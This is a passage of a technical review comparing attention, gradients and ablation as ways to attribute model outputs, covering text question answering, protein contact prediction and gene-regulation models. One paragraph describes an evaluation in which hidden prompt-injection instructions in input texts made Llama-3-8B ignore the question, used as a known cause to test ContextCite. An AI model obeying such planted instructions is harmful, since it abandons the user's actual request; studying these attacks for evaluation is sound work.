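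There are no human reference links for this relation, so they used ablation as the standard. Their first measure removes the k highest-scoring sentences and records the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is ln 10, or about 2.3. A larger drop means that the method found sentences that mattered more to the answer.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all the sentences. It repeatedly removes a random set of sentences and adds up the scores of those that remain to predict how likely the answer is. If three sentences score 5, 2 and 1, the answer should be more likely with the first sentence alone (5) than with the other two together (3). The measure is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the answer.

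ContextCite gets its scores from ablations. It removes a random half of the text, typically 32 to 256 times, and fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability (on the logit scale) from the sentences that remain. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fit pushes most coefficients to zero, and 32 runs can be enough for a text of 98 sentences.

For the attention baseline, Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers, then summed them within each sentence. For the gradient baseline, they summed the L1 norms of the gradients for each sentence's tokens. They tested two models on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summarization.

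ContextCite matched or beat both attention and gradients throughout, even with only 32 ablations. Attention came close to it for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. The more elaborate versions of the baselines did worse than the simpler ones, with attention rollout behind the plain average and gradient × input behind the gradient norm. Ding and colleagues had found the opposite for the two gradient methods in convolutional translation networks, so a method that does well at one language task may do poorly at another.

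One experiment tested ContextCite on texts where the cause of the answer was known in advance, because they contained a hidden instruction that makes the model ignore the question (prompt injection). The instruction changed the output of Llama-3-8B in 91 cases, and ContextCite ranked it first in 90 of them. So ablation reliably finds a strong planted cause, which gives some confidence in using it to judge other methods. Subtler causes are harder to find, and ContextCite sometimes failed to rank the instruction first when it changed only a detail of the answer.

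### Learning which heads to trust

The poor result for Phi seems to have come mostly from averaging the heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned one coefficient per head, and attention then did about as well as ContextCite's approach. The coefficients carried over from single tokens to whole sentences. The largest ones were mostly in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the network for Llama-3.1-8B, so there seems to be no simple rule for choosing heads that would work for both.

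They also applied the method to a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers, to find which thoughts the final answer depended on. The learned coefficients again identified these better than the average attention or the gradient norm did. In a more practical test, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model the same question again. Its answers improved more than when they chose the passages by average attention.

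This doesn't prove that attention is the better source of information. The attention scores were fitted using thousands of ablations, while the gradient baseline used none. The study didn't try fitting coefficients to gradients from different layers, or even smoothing the gradients. The training ablations also blocked attention to tokens instead of deleting them, which may favor a method based on attention.

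### Results from 2026

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested several signals for telling whether a model answered from the supplied text or from what it had learned in training. Each signal gave one number per layer. The paper measured success by the AUC, the probability that a case of one kind scores higher than a case of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. Attention to the supplied text reached 0.846 for Mistral and 0.784 for Llama, and the gradient norm reached 0.500. That gradient was taken at the model's internal vectors and reduced to a single number for the whole layer, so the result is weak evidence of how well gradients rank individual passages.

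Other work aims to reduce the computation that ablation requires. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage in turn. If that number becomes small enough, there will be less reason to use attention or gradients as substitutes for ablation.

But ablation can miss a relevant passage when the model can already answer without it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a correct and relevant passage about a command in an old version of a programming library. Removing the passage may not change the model's output, because the model learned the command in training.

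To test this, they ranked the same passages for a model before and after training it on documents that contained some of the facts. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings changed almost completely. The rank-biased overlap between them was 0.36 to 0.43, depending on which of four attribution methods they used, including ContextCite. Their benchmark has six passages per question, and two unrelated rankings of six passages would have an average overlap of about 0.33 with p set to 0.5, as in their test.

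Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that contributes to the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable for finding which passage supports the answer. But if the question is what the answer depended on, the ranking should change, because the trained model needs the passages less. A low ablation score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could do without it. If attention or gradients rank such a passage highly, the ranking will look wrong when compared with ablation, even though the model may well have used the passage.

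## Contacts between residues in proteins

Protein structures provide a reference for checking pair scores, independent of both human annotators and the model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, often a few hundred long. Almost any protein can be written as a string in a 20-letter alphabet, with one letter for each standard amino acid. The chain folds, bringing distant parts together, and experiments such as X-ray crystallography can measure which residues end up close to each other in space.

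Most protein language models are trained like BERT, to predict hidden letters in a sequence from the visible ones, over millions of proteins. All of them learn from sequences alone, so researchers can use the proteins' structures to check whether the highest-scoring pairs of residues touch. They can do this for thousands of proteins, which makes it one of the strongest tests of rankings by gradients and by attention weights.

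### Contacts, precision and coevolution

Two residues are in contact if they lie within a set distance of each other. The usual limit is 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a meter) between their beta carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains. Residues close together in the chain are often in contact, so ranking pairs by their distance along the chain would find many contacts. Studies therefore concentrate on long-range pairs, which are at least 24 positions apart.

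For a protein of L residues, long-range precision at L is the share of the L highest-scoring long-range pairs that are contacts. Precision at L/2 uses half as many pairs. A protein with 200 residues has 15,576 long-range pairs, and precision at L/2 is calculated from the top 100. If 200 of the 15,576 pairs are contacts, a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.013.

Sequences contain information about contacts because residues that touch tend to evolve together. If a large residue packs against a small one, a mutation that enlarges the small one may stop the protein from folding unless another mutation shrinks its partner. Across related proteins from many species, the two positions therefore change together, which biologists call coevolution. A network that predicts hidden residues can use this because one residue of such a pair helps predict the other.

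Biologists used coevolution long before protein language models. They align related sequences, with one column for each position, and fit a statistical model, often a Potts model. A Potts model gives every pair of positions a 20 by 20 table of couplings, with one coupling for each combination of amino acids. Fitting all the pairs together helps to separate direct from indirect relationships. For example, residues A and C may change together without touching because both touch B.

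### Reading contacts from attention

*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found attention heads in protein models whose weights fell on contacts significantly more often than the background frequency of contacts would predict. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a method for predicting contacts in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*. They used ESM-1b, a 650-million-parameter model with 33 layers of 20 heads, so one run on a protein gives 660 tables of attention weights.

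A contact has no direction, so the first step is to symmetrize each table by adding the weight from i to j and the weight from j to i. The next step is the average product correction,

F′ᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − FᵢFⱼ / F,

where Fᵢⱼ is the symmetrized score, Fᵢ is the sum of row i, Fⱼ is the sum of column j, and F is the sum of the whole table. The subtracted term is the score we would expect if each residue simply had its own general level of attention. In a protein of 100 residues, the entries of a symmetrized table add up to 200. If residues i and j both have a row sum of 4, a score of 0.08 between them falls to 0.08 − 16/200 = 0. If both have a row sum of 1, the same score falls only to 0.075. The correction thus lowers the scores of residues that attract attention from everywhere, as an attention sink does.

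In the last step, Rao and colleagues combined the heads by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether two residues touch from the pair's 660 corrected scores. A penalty pushed most coefficients to zero, leaving 102 heads. One of the heads had a strongly positive coefficient for contacts between close neighbors in the chain and a strongly negative one for long-range contacts, so an average over all heads would mix opposing signals.

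Rao and colleagues used only 20 known structures for fitting and reached an average precision of 53.3 percent at L/2 on 14,842 other proteins. Gremlin, a program that fits a Potts model to an alignment, reached 52.2 percent with the best alignments available and 43.1 percent with alignments made only from the sequences used to train the language models. The best single head reached 38.1 percent, and a plain mean of the ten heads with the largest coefficients reached 49.4 percent.

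Some of the errors may be due to the reference structures. The wrong pairs were very likely to lie within four positions of a true contact. In one protein that works as a pair of identical chains, the apparent errors were contacts between the two copies, which a structure of a single chain doesn't include.

### The categorical Jacobian

The alternative to reading attention is to change the input and measure how the output responds. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced the categorical Jacobian for this purpose. The procedure has five steps:

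1. Run the model on the original sequence and record the logits, which are 20 numbers for each position.
2. Replace the residue at position i with amino acid a, run the model again and subtract the original logits. This gives J[i, a, j, b], the change in the logit of amino acid b at position j. Repeat for every amino acid at every position.
3. Center the values by subtracting their averages, so that only the differences between amino acids remain.
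4. Reduce the 20 by 20 values for each pair of positions to one number, Sᵢⱼ = √(Σₐ Σ_b J[i, a, j, b]²).
5. Symmetrize the scores and apply the average product correction.

Each residue can be replaced with 19 other amino acids, so a protein of L residues takes 19L + 1 forward passes, including one for the original sequence. For 200 residues that is 3,801 passes, whereas the attention method needs one.

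The categorical Jacobian records how a model's output changes when one amino acid is substituted for another, so despite its name it doesn't contain derivatives. The model receives each residue as 20 numbers, a 1 for the amino acid that is present and 0 for the others, and a substitution moves the 1 to another place instead of changing the numbers slightly. In a Potts model, a change of any size gives the same couplings. In ESM-2, a newer family of models than ESM-1b, Zhang and colleagues found that small changes barely moved the output, while larger ones gave better contact maps and full substitutions gave the best. Results for the categorical Jacobian therefore probably overstate how well plain input gradients would do.

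On 1,431 proteins, the categorical Jacobian of the ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters had an average precision of 0.80 at L/2, compared with 0.67 for a linear coevolution model. The contact predictor that comes with ESM-2 scored 0.87. It uses the attention tables and was trained on known structures, while the categorical Jacobian uses substitutions and no structural labels. Zhang and colleagues used a looser definition of a contact than Rao and colleagues, 10 ångströms between alpha carbons (carbon atoms in the backbone), so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

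### A direct comparison in 2026

In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) compared the two approaches across nine protein models, using a simpler attention method than the regression. He ranked each model's heads by their precision on ten proteins with known structures. For every other protein, he averaged the corrected tables of the ten best heads, without fitting any weights.

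Thorstenson used 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' set to reproduce earlier results. Because the models' training data probably included many of these sequences or close relatives, his primary test used 29 newer proteins. Their structures date from September 2022 or later, and none had a close match in a large sequence database. He chose the attention heads for the primary test using ten other proteins that had passed the same filter.

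Some of the models don't provide the logits that the categorical Jacobian needs, so for AMPLIFY, ProtT5 and ProGen2, Thorstenson instead measured how far a substitution moved the model's internal vectors. In the ESM-2 models where both versions were possible, the precisions of the two versions correlated at about 0.95 across proteins. The table gives the average long-range precision at L/2, and a dash marks a comparison that the study didn't include.

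| Model | 200 proteins, ten heads | 200 proteins, categorical Jacobian | 29 new proteins, ten heads | 29 new proteins, categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.211 | 0.234 | – | – |
| ESM-2, 35 million | 0.483 | 0.473 | – | – |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.667 | 0.655 | – | – |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.762 | 0.733 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
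| ESM-1b | 0.661 | 0.641 | 0.348 | 0.289 |
| AMPLIFY, 350 million | 0.539 | 0.490 | – | – |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ProGen2-xlarge | 0.112 | 0.056 | – | – |

The mean of ten heads beat the categorical Jacobian in every model with at least 35 million parameters, by one to six points on the 200 proteins. In the four models that Thorstenson compared on both sets, the lead was two to five points on the 200 proteins and six to nine on the new ones. The four comparisons on new proteins all use the same 29 proteins, so they aren't independent confirmations.

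Two of the models that read a sequence in both directions were exceptions. In the smallest ESM-2 model, the categorical Jacobian was more accurate than attention, because one head carries most of the contact signal and adding more heads dilutes it. With three heads instead of ten, attention reached 0.27 and beat the Jacobian, but Thorstenson chose three after trying several numbers of heads on the test proteins. The other exception was a 300-million-parameter version of ESM Cambrian, the successor to ESM-2. The two methods were nearly equal on the 200 proteins, and attention was clearly ahead only on newer ones. Both methods are more accurate with larger models. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found the categorical Jacobian consistently more accurate for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 than for the smallest.

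Both methods lost a lot of precision on the new proteins. For ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, precision fell by 30 points with attention and by 36 with the categorical Jacobian. Some of the earlier precision may have come from sequences the models had memorized, but the new proteins may also be harder, so Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of memorization.

The two rankings agree far more closely than most of the rankings for text. Their top L/2 pairs had an average Jaccard index of about 0.59, which means the two lists shared roughly three-quarters of their pairs. In a protein of 200 residues, two unrelated lists of 100 long-range pairs would share less than one pair on average. Some of this agreement comes from how the heads were selected, because both lists contain many true contacts. Adding the two scores didn't improve on attention alone, so Thorstenson found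 no sign that the categorical Jacobian detects contacts the selected heads miss.

The attention method is also much faster than the categorical Jacobian. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the median time per protein on one graphics processor was 0.05 seconds with the attention method and 87 seconds with the categorical Jacobian.

### Models that read in one direction

ProGen2 is a causal model, which predicts each residue only from those before it. In the larger of the two versions that Thorstenson tested, the best single attention head had a precision of only 0.19, and averaging ten heads lowered it further. The best head in the smaller version had a precision of 0.03. The methods based on substitutions also failed, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

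The causal models may fail because a symmetric relation between two positions is less useful to a model in which information can flow in only one direction. But ProGen2 also differs from the other models in its design and training data, and both causal models belong to the same family. Thorstenson therefore reports only an association between reading in one direction and the failure.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, found contact heads in Qwen3-8B, a causal language model for chat, after adapting it to predict protein structures from the output of a separate protein model. The adapted model can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones while it processes a protein, so this finding doesn't contradict the ProGen2 result.

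Lu and colleagues found that in a version of Qwen trained only to fold proteins, a small set of attention heads that track contacts carries out the folding. Some of these heads also match repeated tokens in the original Qwen model. The heads one would select for a contact map therefore seem to be part of how the folding model predicts a structure. Thorstenson's comparison doesn't test this for the other models.

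### How much the known contacts help

Using known contacts to select the heads gives attention an advantage, because the categorical Jacobian uses no structures. Thorstenson also measured how well attention does without this help on the 29 new proteins, using ESM-2 with 650 million parameters.

| Method | Known structures used | Precision at L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 660 heads | None | 0.163 |
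| Mean of the heads in the last 30 percent of layers | None | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | None | 0.369 |
| Best single head | 10 | 0.396 |
| Logistic regression over all heads | 50 | 0.457 |
| Mean of the ten best heads | 10 | 0.459 |

Without known structures, the categorical Jacobian clearly beats attention. Even the mean of the late layers' attention is 7 points behind, and the idea of using only those layers came from an earlier study that had located the contact heads. Attention's lead therefore comes entirely from the known structures. The comparison didn't use known structures to improve the categorical Jacobian, for example by learning from the ten proteins which amino acid substitutions are most informative. If both methods had used the same information, the gap might have been smaller, or the categorical Jacobian might have won.

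Selecting the heads takes only a few known structures. When Thorstenson repeated the selection with random sets of three structures instead of 50, the ten best heads were nearly the same and precision did not fall. The selection happens only once per model, so those few structures are enough for all later proteins. The regression did no better than the plain mean in this test, so the gain came from finding the right heads and not from weighting them. (Thorstenson writes that Rao and colleagues had already found the mean better than their regression, but in their results the mean was about four points worse.) The average product correction also made almost no difference. Without it, the mean of the ten heads was 0.463.

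Measured structures may not be necessary for selecting heads. When Rao and colleagues trained their regression on contacts predicted by Gremlin instead of real contacts, the precision at L/2 was 51.3 percent, only two points lower than with structures. This still requires alignments for 20 proteins as outside information about which pairs are related. A researcher could perhaps use the categorical Jacobian of a few proteins in the same way, then apply the chosen heads to all the others.

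The advantage matters more in fields with few reliable references. Protein researchers have many thousands of structures and need only three. The first three rows of the table correspond to the situation of a biologist who doesn't yet know any true links between genes. That biologist has to guess which heads to use, and the method based on substitutions is better.

### Renaming the amino acids

People often take a precise contact map as evidence that a model computes coevolution, as a Potts model does. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by shuffling the 20 amino acid letters in the same way everywhere, so that every leucine could become a lysine and every lysine a glycine. This relabeling doesn't affect how strongly two columns of an alignment change together.

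A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment must therefore give the same contacts. If P is the matrix that renames the amino acids, the 20 by 20 table of couplings Wᵢⱼ becomes PᵀWᵢⱼP. This only reorders the table's rows and columns, so the sum of its squared entries, on which the contact score depends, stays the same. The proof assumes that the fitting procedure treats all amino acids alike and that the gap symbol is not renamed.

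Batra and Keluskar then measured the share of each language model's original top L/2 pairs that remained after the renaming. They used the categorical Jacobian for ESM-2. In a milder version of the test, they exchanged letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as leucine, isoleucine, valine and methionine. This changed 15 of the 20 letters, because the other five have no similar partner.

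| Model | All 20 letters exchanged at random | Exchanged within similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 0.056 | 0.414 |

Randomly renaming the amino acids removed nearly all the contacts that ESM-2 had originally predicted. On ubiquitin, a small protein, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316. Exchanges between similar amino acids affected larger models less, but random renaming was as damaging at 3 billion parameters as at 8 million.

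The loss depended on the choice of replacement amino acids, not just their number. In the protein cytochrome c, exchanges within groups changed 76 of the 104 residues, and ESM-2 kept 70 percent of its top pairs. When Batra and Keluskar put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, it kept about 1 percent. Exchanging similar amino acids didn't always preserve the map, however. In protein G, it left only 7 percent of the pairs.

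ESM-2's own contact predictor, which uses attention, has the same problem as the categorical Jacobian. It kept 3 percent of its pairs after random renaming and 79 percent after exchanges within groups. Attention and substitutions fail in the same cases here, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the model arrives at its contacts.

Batra and Keluskar conclude that contact precision can't prove that a model computes contacts through coevolution. This is right if "computes" means working out from an alignment which columns change together, regardless of what the letters stand for. The strongest evidence comes from MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment as input but still lost most of its contacts when given the same renamed sequences as the Potts model.

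The test is less conclusive for ESM-2 because the Potts model is refitted to the renamed sequences, while ESM-2 keeps the parameters it learned from ordinary ones. A copy of ESM-2 trained from scratch on renamed proteins would presumably find the contacts again, since an untrained network has not learned anything about the letters. ESM-2 reads one sequence at a time, without an alignment, so whatever it has learned about coevolution must be in its parameters, in terms of real amino acids. Renaming makes that information useless even if it is correct.

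Zhang and colleagues proposed that ESM-2 stores coevolution as pairs of short sequence patterns that it has learned to associate. They hid an entire sequence except for two short segments that touch each other, then revealed more of it. Revealing about 16 residues next to each segment restored the predicted contacts in half of the cases and was about three times as effective as revealing residues at random. In one protein, the predicted contact between two helices was missing with 13 residues revealed on each side and complete with 14. They interpret these results as evidence that the model recognizes such pairs, which would also explain why it fails when the amino acid letters change.

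Unfamiliar input could be a simpler explanation for the failure, since no natural protein looks like a renamed one. Batra and Keluskar found that the probability ESM-2 assigned to a sequence stopped falling after they had exchanged six letters, while the overlap with the original contacts fell by another factor of ten or more. Unfamiliarity, at least as measured by this probability, therefore explains only part of the failure. Their main experiment covers nine short proteins and counts pairs as little as 12 positions apart, so it is unclear how much of a contact map would remain after renaming in longer proteins.

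## Regulatory DNA and relations between genes

Biologists can measure which residues of a protein touch, but they have no equally complete reference for which stretches of DNA control which genes. Many genes depend on enhancers, short regions of DNA that raise a gene's activity when transcription factors bind to them. An enhancer can be hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away from its gene, so biologists can't tell which gene it controls from its location alone.

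CRISPR interference is one way to test which genes a DNA site affects. A guide molecule brings a blocking protein to the site, which silences it without cutting the DNA, and the experimenters count RNA copies to see which genes have become more or less active. They can silence an enhancer or turn down a gene by blocking the place where the cell starts to copy it. These experiments test causes, although a gene may respond only because other genes changed first. The results are also noisy. Ota notes that only 56 percent of the genes that responded to the loss of the transcription factor GFI1B in one screen did so in another.

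### Attention and gradients on DNA

The first version of Ota's model, from January 2026, predicts how strongly a gene responds when experimenters silence an enhancer. It receives a window of 114,688 DNA letters centered on the enhancer and divided into 896 positions. The vector for each position comes from Enformer, an older network that predicts gene activity and protein binding from DNA. Enformer's developers compared attention, gradient × input and simulated mutations on enhancers in 2021. Ota's model also receives vectors for genes and proteins, but only the DNA varies between examples. On 996 enhancer–gene pairs whose enhancers weren't in the training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects.

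For 100 of these pairs, Ota ranked the positions by attention weight and by the L2 norm of the gradient. The two top-20 lists shared only 2.2 positions on average, but that is still about five times the 0.45 expected by chance.

Chance can't explain the difference over 100 pairs, but the location of positions within the window might. If both methods tend to pick positions from the same parts of the window, their lists will overlap whatever the DNA contains. Comparing the attention list from one example with the gradient list from another would show how much of the overlap depends on the particular enhancer.

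Ota takes the low overlap as a sign that the methods measure different things, one what the model considers and the other what drives its prediction. The two quantities do differ in roughly this way, but the attention weights in this model were so close to uniform, at about 0.0011 per position, that the overlap would probably have been low anyway. To make a peak visible in a plot, Ota sharpened the weights with a setting that turns a 5 percent difference between two weights into an 18 percent difference. Sharpening doesn't change the order of the weights, so the top 20 still depended on tiny differences in the original values.

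The attention profiles of different genes also had correlations above 0.99 with each other, so the layer can't indicate which positions regulate which gene. Ota attributes the similarity to the fixed gene vectors and to the window, which is centered on the enhancer and doesn't directly represent the gene's starting point. The fixed vectors explain why a gene's query is the same in every example, but not why 2,360 genes with different vectors have nearly the same profile. The missing starting points seem a better explanation, because without them the model has little to connect a particular gene with a particular position.

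The DNA can also influence the prediction without going through these attention weights, because the model pools the 896 DNA vectors directly into its summary of the cell using a separate set of weights. The gradient includes this direct route, but the attention weights from genes to DNA don't. If the prediction relies mostly on the direct route, the gradient should follow the pooling weights more closely, and they would have been a better comparison.

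The distances between the attention peaks and the enhancer are no evidence that attention had learned anything about regulation. The peaks were on average 30 kilobases (thousand letters) from the enhancer, and 82 percent were within 50 kilobases. Ota points out that these distances are typical of enhancers and their genes, but positions picked at random from the window would have an average distance of 28.7 kilobases, with 87 percent within 50.

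### The FNDC5 example

Ota examined one enhancer in detail, chosen only because it had the largest measured effect in the test set. Silencing this enhancer lowers the activity of the gene FNDC5 by about 73 percent, although the gene is 726 kilobases away, far outside the model's window.

Attention peaked 47.4 kilobases from the enhancer, on the side away from FNDC5. The gradient peaked 56.7 kilobases from the enhancer, on the side toward FNDC5, at a known binding site of CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops. Ota proposes that CTCF at this site anchors a loop that brings the enhancer close to the gene.

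To test this, Ota used Hi-C data, which record how often two stretches of DNA touch in the nucleus. In the same type of cell, the enhancer and the start of FNDC5 touched more often than expected at that distance. This supports the idea that the enhancer acts on FNDC5 directly, but the CRISPR experiment had already shown that it affects the gene. The contact does not involve the gradient site, which is a CTCF site, but Ota's abstract describes that site as touching both the enhancer and the gene.

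The CTCF site isn't strong evidence for the gradient over attention either, because the attention peak also overlaps a known CTCF site. A random position would rarely overlap one, since the genome has about 55,000 such sites, or about two per window on average. But Enformer learned from measurements of CTCF binding, so its vectors may be distinctive at these sites, which could produce peaks in both attention and gradients whether or not the site is related to FNDC5. Ota acknowledges that the analysis doesn't separate Enformer's contribution from what the new model learned, and that only an experiment such as deleting the site could show whether it matters.

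The gradient peak is also only about 0.7 kilobases from the edge of the window. Networks can behave differently at the edges of their input, so it would be worth checking whether the gradient is high there in other examples.

### DNA contacts across more genes

Later versions of the model give more informative attention weights. Ota found that in version II, the 10 percent of DNA positions with the most attention contained about 77 percent of the CTCF sites, averaged over 28 genes, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Enformer's vectors could again be part of the reason. Ota points out that several trained layers transform the vectors before this attention step, but those layers may simply preserve a signal that was already there. Running the same test on a network with untrained attention layers would help show whether this is the case.

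In *Central Dogma Transformer III*, Ota (2026) adds a prediction of proteins on the cell surface and checks attention against Hi-C data for 25 genes. On average, the 20 positions with the most attention touched the start of the gene 1.30 times as often as 20 random positions. The ratio was above 1 for 16 of the 25 genes, and chance alone would give 16 or more about 11 percent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gave a P value of 0.020, but a permutation test gave 0.088.

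Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because DNA contacts become much rarer with distance. The windows are centered on the perturbed sites, which here are the starts of the genes. If attention is highest near the middle of the window, high-attention positions will have more contacts than random ones, even if the model has learned nothing about loops. Random positions at the same distances would make a fairer comparison.

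The test of gradients was much smaller. Ota reports a correlation of 0.44 between gradient importance and CTCF binding, based on only two genes. Neither this test nor the Hi-C test compares attention and gradients on the same genes with the same measure.

### From DNA to relations between genes

Version II also relates genes to one another, because it receives the measured activity of 2,361 genes in each cell. Ota left five perturbed genes out of training, so the training data included no cells in which experimenters had turned those genes down. One of them was GFI1B, which helps control the development of blood cells.

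To test attention, Ota ranked the genes once by their attention weights in GFI1B's row and once by how much they changed in the experiment. The top 100 genes in each list had 28 in common, which is 6.6 times the 4.2 expected by chance (100²/2,361). The probability of random lists overlapping this much is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The weights in GFI1B's row show which genes its vector takes information from, whereas the experiment measured which genes respond to GFI1B. Ota labels these weights "downstream", which is the reverse of how information flows in the layer. The overlap is still real, but it may reflect genes that are active together more than genes that GFI1B controls.

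For the gradients, Ota used the importance score that averages the absolute derivatives, with respect to each input gene, of the 100 predicted genes that changed most in the experiment. Across all 2,361 genes, this score's Pearson correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.82, ranging from 0.76 to 0.86 for the five held-out genes. Ota also simulated a knockdown by setting a gene's input to zero, but the predicted changes had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the measured effects.

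| Score | How Ota compared it with measured effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in GFI1B's row | Overlap of the top 100 genes | 28 genes, 6.6 times chance |
| Gradient importance | Pearson correlation over all genes, five perturbed genes | 0.82 on average |
| Simulated knockdown | Correlation with predicted changes | About 0.07 |

These figures don't show that gradients work better than attention. An overlap of 28 genes and a correlation of 0.82 are on different scales, and the attention result covers one perturbed gene while the gradient result covers five. Ota never compared the two rankings directly, so it isn't known how many genes appear in the top 100 of both. Computing both measures for both rankings would take little extra work.

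### Is the gradient result circular?

Ota used the measured effects to choose the 100 predicted genes, then compared the resulting scores with the same measured effects. Ota argues that this is not circular because the training gave the model no information about which input genes are influential. Gradient importance measures a gene's influence as an input, while the measured effect is the gene's own change as an output, so a gene could change a lot without influencing others, or the reverse. Ota therefore interprets the correlation between the two as a real finding that genes that respond strongly also tend to be hubs of regulation.

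This defense is right about the training, but the two quantities aren't fully separate, because the average for a gene among the 100 outputs includes the derivative of that gene's prediction with respect to its own activity. Suppose that derivative is 1 for every gene, and every derivative between different genes is 0.02. A gene among the 100 outputs would score (99 × 0.02 + 1)/100 ≈ 0.030, and every other gene would score 0.02. The genes with the largest measured effects would then rank first just because Ota had selected them as outputs. The real derivatives may not have this pattern, but it would be easy to check whether this affects the ranking by leaving out each gene's derivative with respect to itself, or by choosing the output genes without using the experiment.

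Because gradient importance ranks single genes and not pairs, it also gives little information about the gene that the experimenters turned down. Ota notes that three of the five held-out genes, CD44, TFRC and TNFSF9, aren't among the input genes, so the Jacobian has no column for them. The DNA is the model's only source of information about which site was perturbed.

This makes the contrast with simulated knockdown less informative. Ota says the correlation is low (0.07) because a cell with no activity of a gene is too unlike the training data, while a gradient stays close to real cells. That may well be part of the reason, but the two methods also measure different things. A simulated knockdown measures what one gene does to the others, while gradient importance measures which genes matter in general. A fair test of small changes against large ones would compare the knockdown with the Jacobian's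 column for the same gene.

Version III includes something close to this. Ota takes the derivatives of the predicted surface proteins with respect to the activity of a single gene, CD52. For the 65 proteins that the cells express, derivatives computed at the average undisturbed cell had a correlation of 0.94 with those from cells in which experimenters had turned down CD52. The scores are therefore stable, which is useful but doesn't show that they are correct.

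The signs of these derivatives are puzzling. The protein FCGR2A has a positive derivative, which should mean that it falls when CD52 falls. But Ota lists it as a protein that the gradient predicts will rise after the knockdown, and the measured amount did rise. Unless the published table reverses the signs, the gradient gives the wrong direction.

Ota also interprets the gradient ranking for TFRC, whose protein brings iron into cells. Of the 30 highest-ranked genes, 24 have a plausible link to a lack of iron or to blocking this protein. But the links include broad functions such as protein folding, RNA processing and cell survival, and Ota doesn't say how many of 30 random genes would have one. The 30 genes' scores are also close together, ranging from 0.037 down to 0.029.

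### How much variance alone can predict

Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a method can seem good at finding a particular gene's targets when it has only found the genes that respond easily. Kendiukhov tested for this problem in February 2026. The study covers two models trained on tens of millions of cells, scGPT and Geneformer, but its main tests against CRISPR experiments use Geneformer.

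For each of 280 genes that experimenters had silenced in leukemia cells, Kendiukhov scored the other genes by their attention weights with the silenced gene. The AUC is the probability that an affected gene scores higher than an unaffected one. It was 0.704 for attention and 0.703 for the rank correlation between the genes' activity levels, so the large model did no better than a simple calculation on one dataset.

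The variance of each gene's activity did much better than either, with an AUC of 0.88 on a set of 151 silenced genes. Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters silence, so it contains no information about pairs. Average activity and the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected also beat attention. Gene-level confounds like these make a gene more likely to be affected, or its change easier to detect, and they can also raise its pair scores.

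A weak score can still improve a strong one, so Kendiukhov combined the three gene-level features in one model, which reached an AUC of 0.895, and then added attention. This lowered the AUC by 0.0004, and adding the correlation between genes lowered it by 0.002. The test included almost 560,000 pairs of genes, so even a small benefit should have been visible. More flexible models and harder ways of splitting the data gave much the same result.

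Another test compared each affected gene with five unaffected ones that had similar average activity, variance and rates of detection. The AUC of attention fell to 0.61, which is still above 0.5. But attention again added nothing to the gene-level features, so the matching may have been imperfect.

The paper's title says that attention captures co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together, but Kendiukhov qualifies this in the supplement. Attention in one late layer recovered known links between transcription factors and their targets with an AUC of 0.75, and 97 percent of its association with these links remained after controlling for co-expression. Properties of single genes are a larger problem than co-expression. In a separate test in another layer, controlling for them removed about 76 percent of attention's above-chance signal for known links, but only about 9 percent of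 the signal from correlation between genes. Attention thus contains some information about regulation, but it didn't help to predict which genes a perturbation affects.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory links. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads left the AUC between 0.701 and 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads play no special causal role in predicting the effects of perturbations.

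The experiment may show less than this. The AUC measures how well Geneformer's attention weights identify affected genes, not how well Geneformer makes its own predictions. If Kendiukhov still read the weights from layer 13 after removing the heads, as the baseline of 0.704 suggests, removing anything later in the network couldn't have changed the result. The other figures fit this explanation. Removing all the heads in layer 14 or the feed-forward steps in layers 13 to 15 left the AUC exactly the same, while removing the feed-forward step in layer 8, which comes earlier, lowered it.

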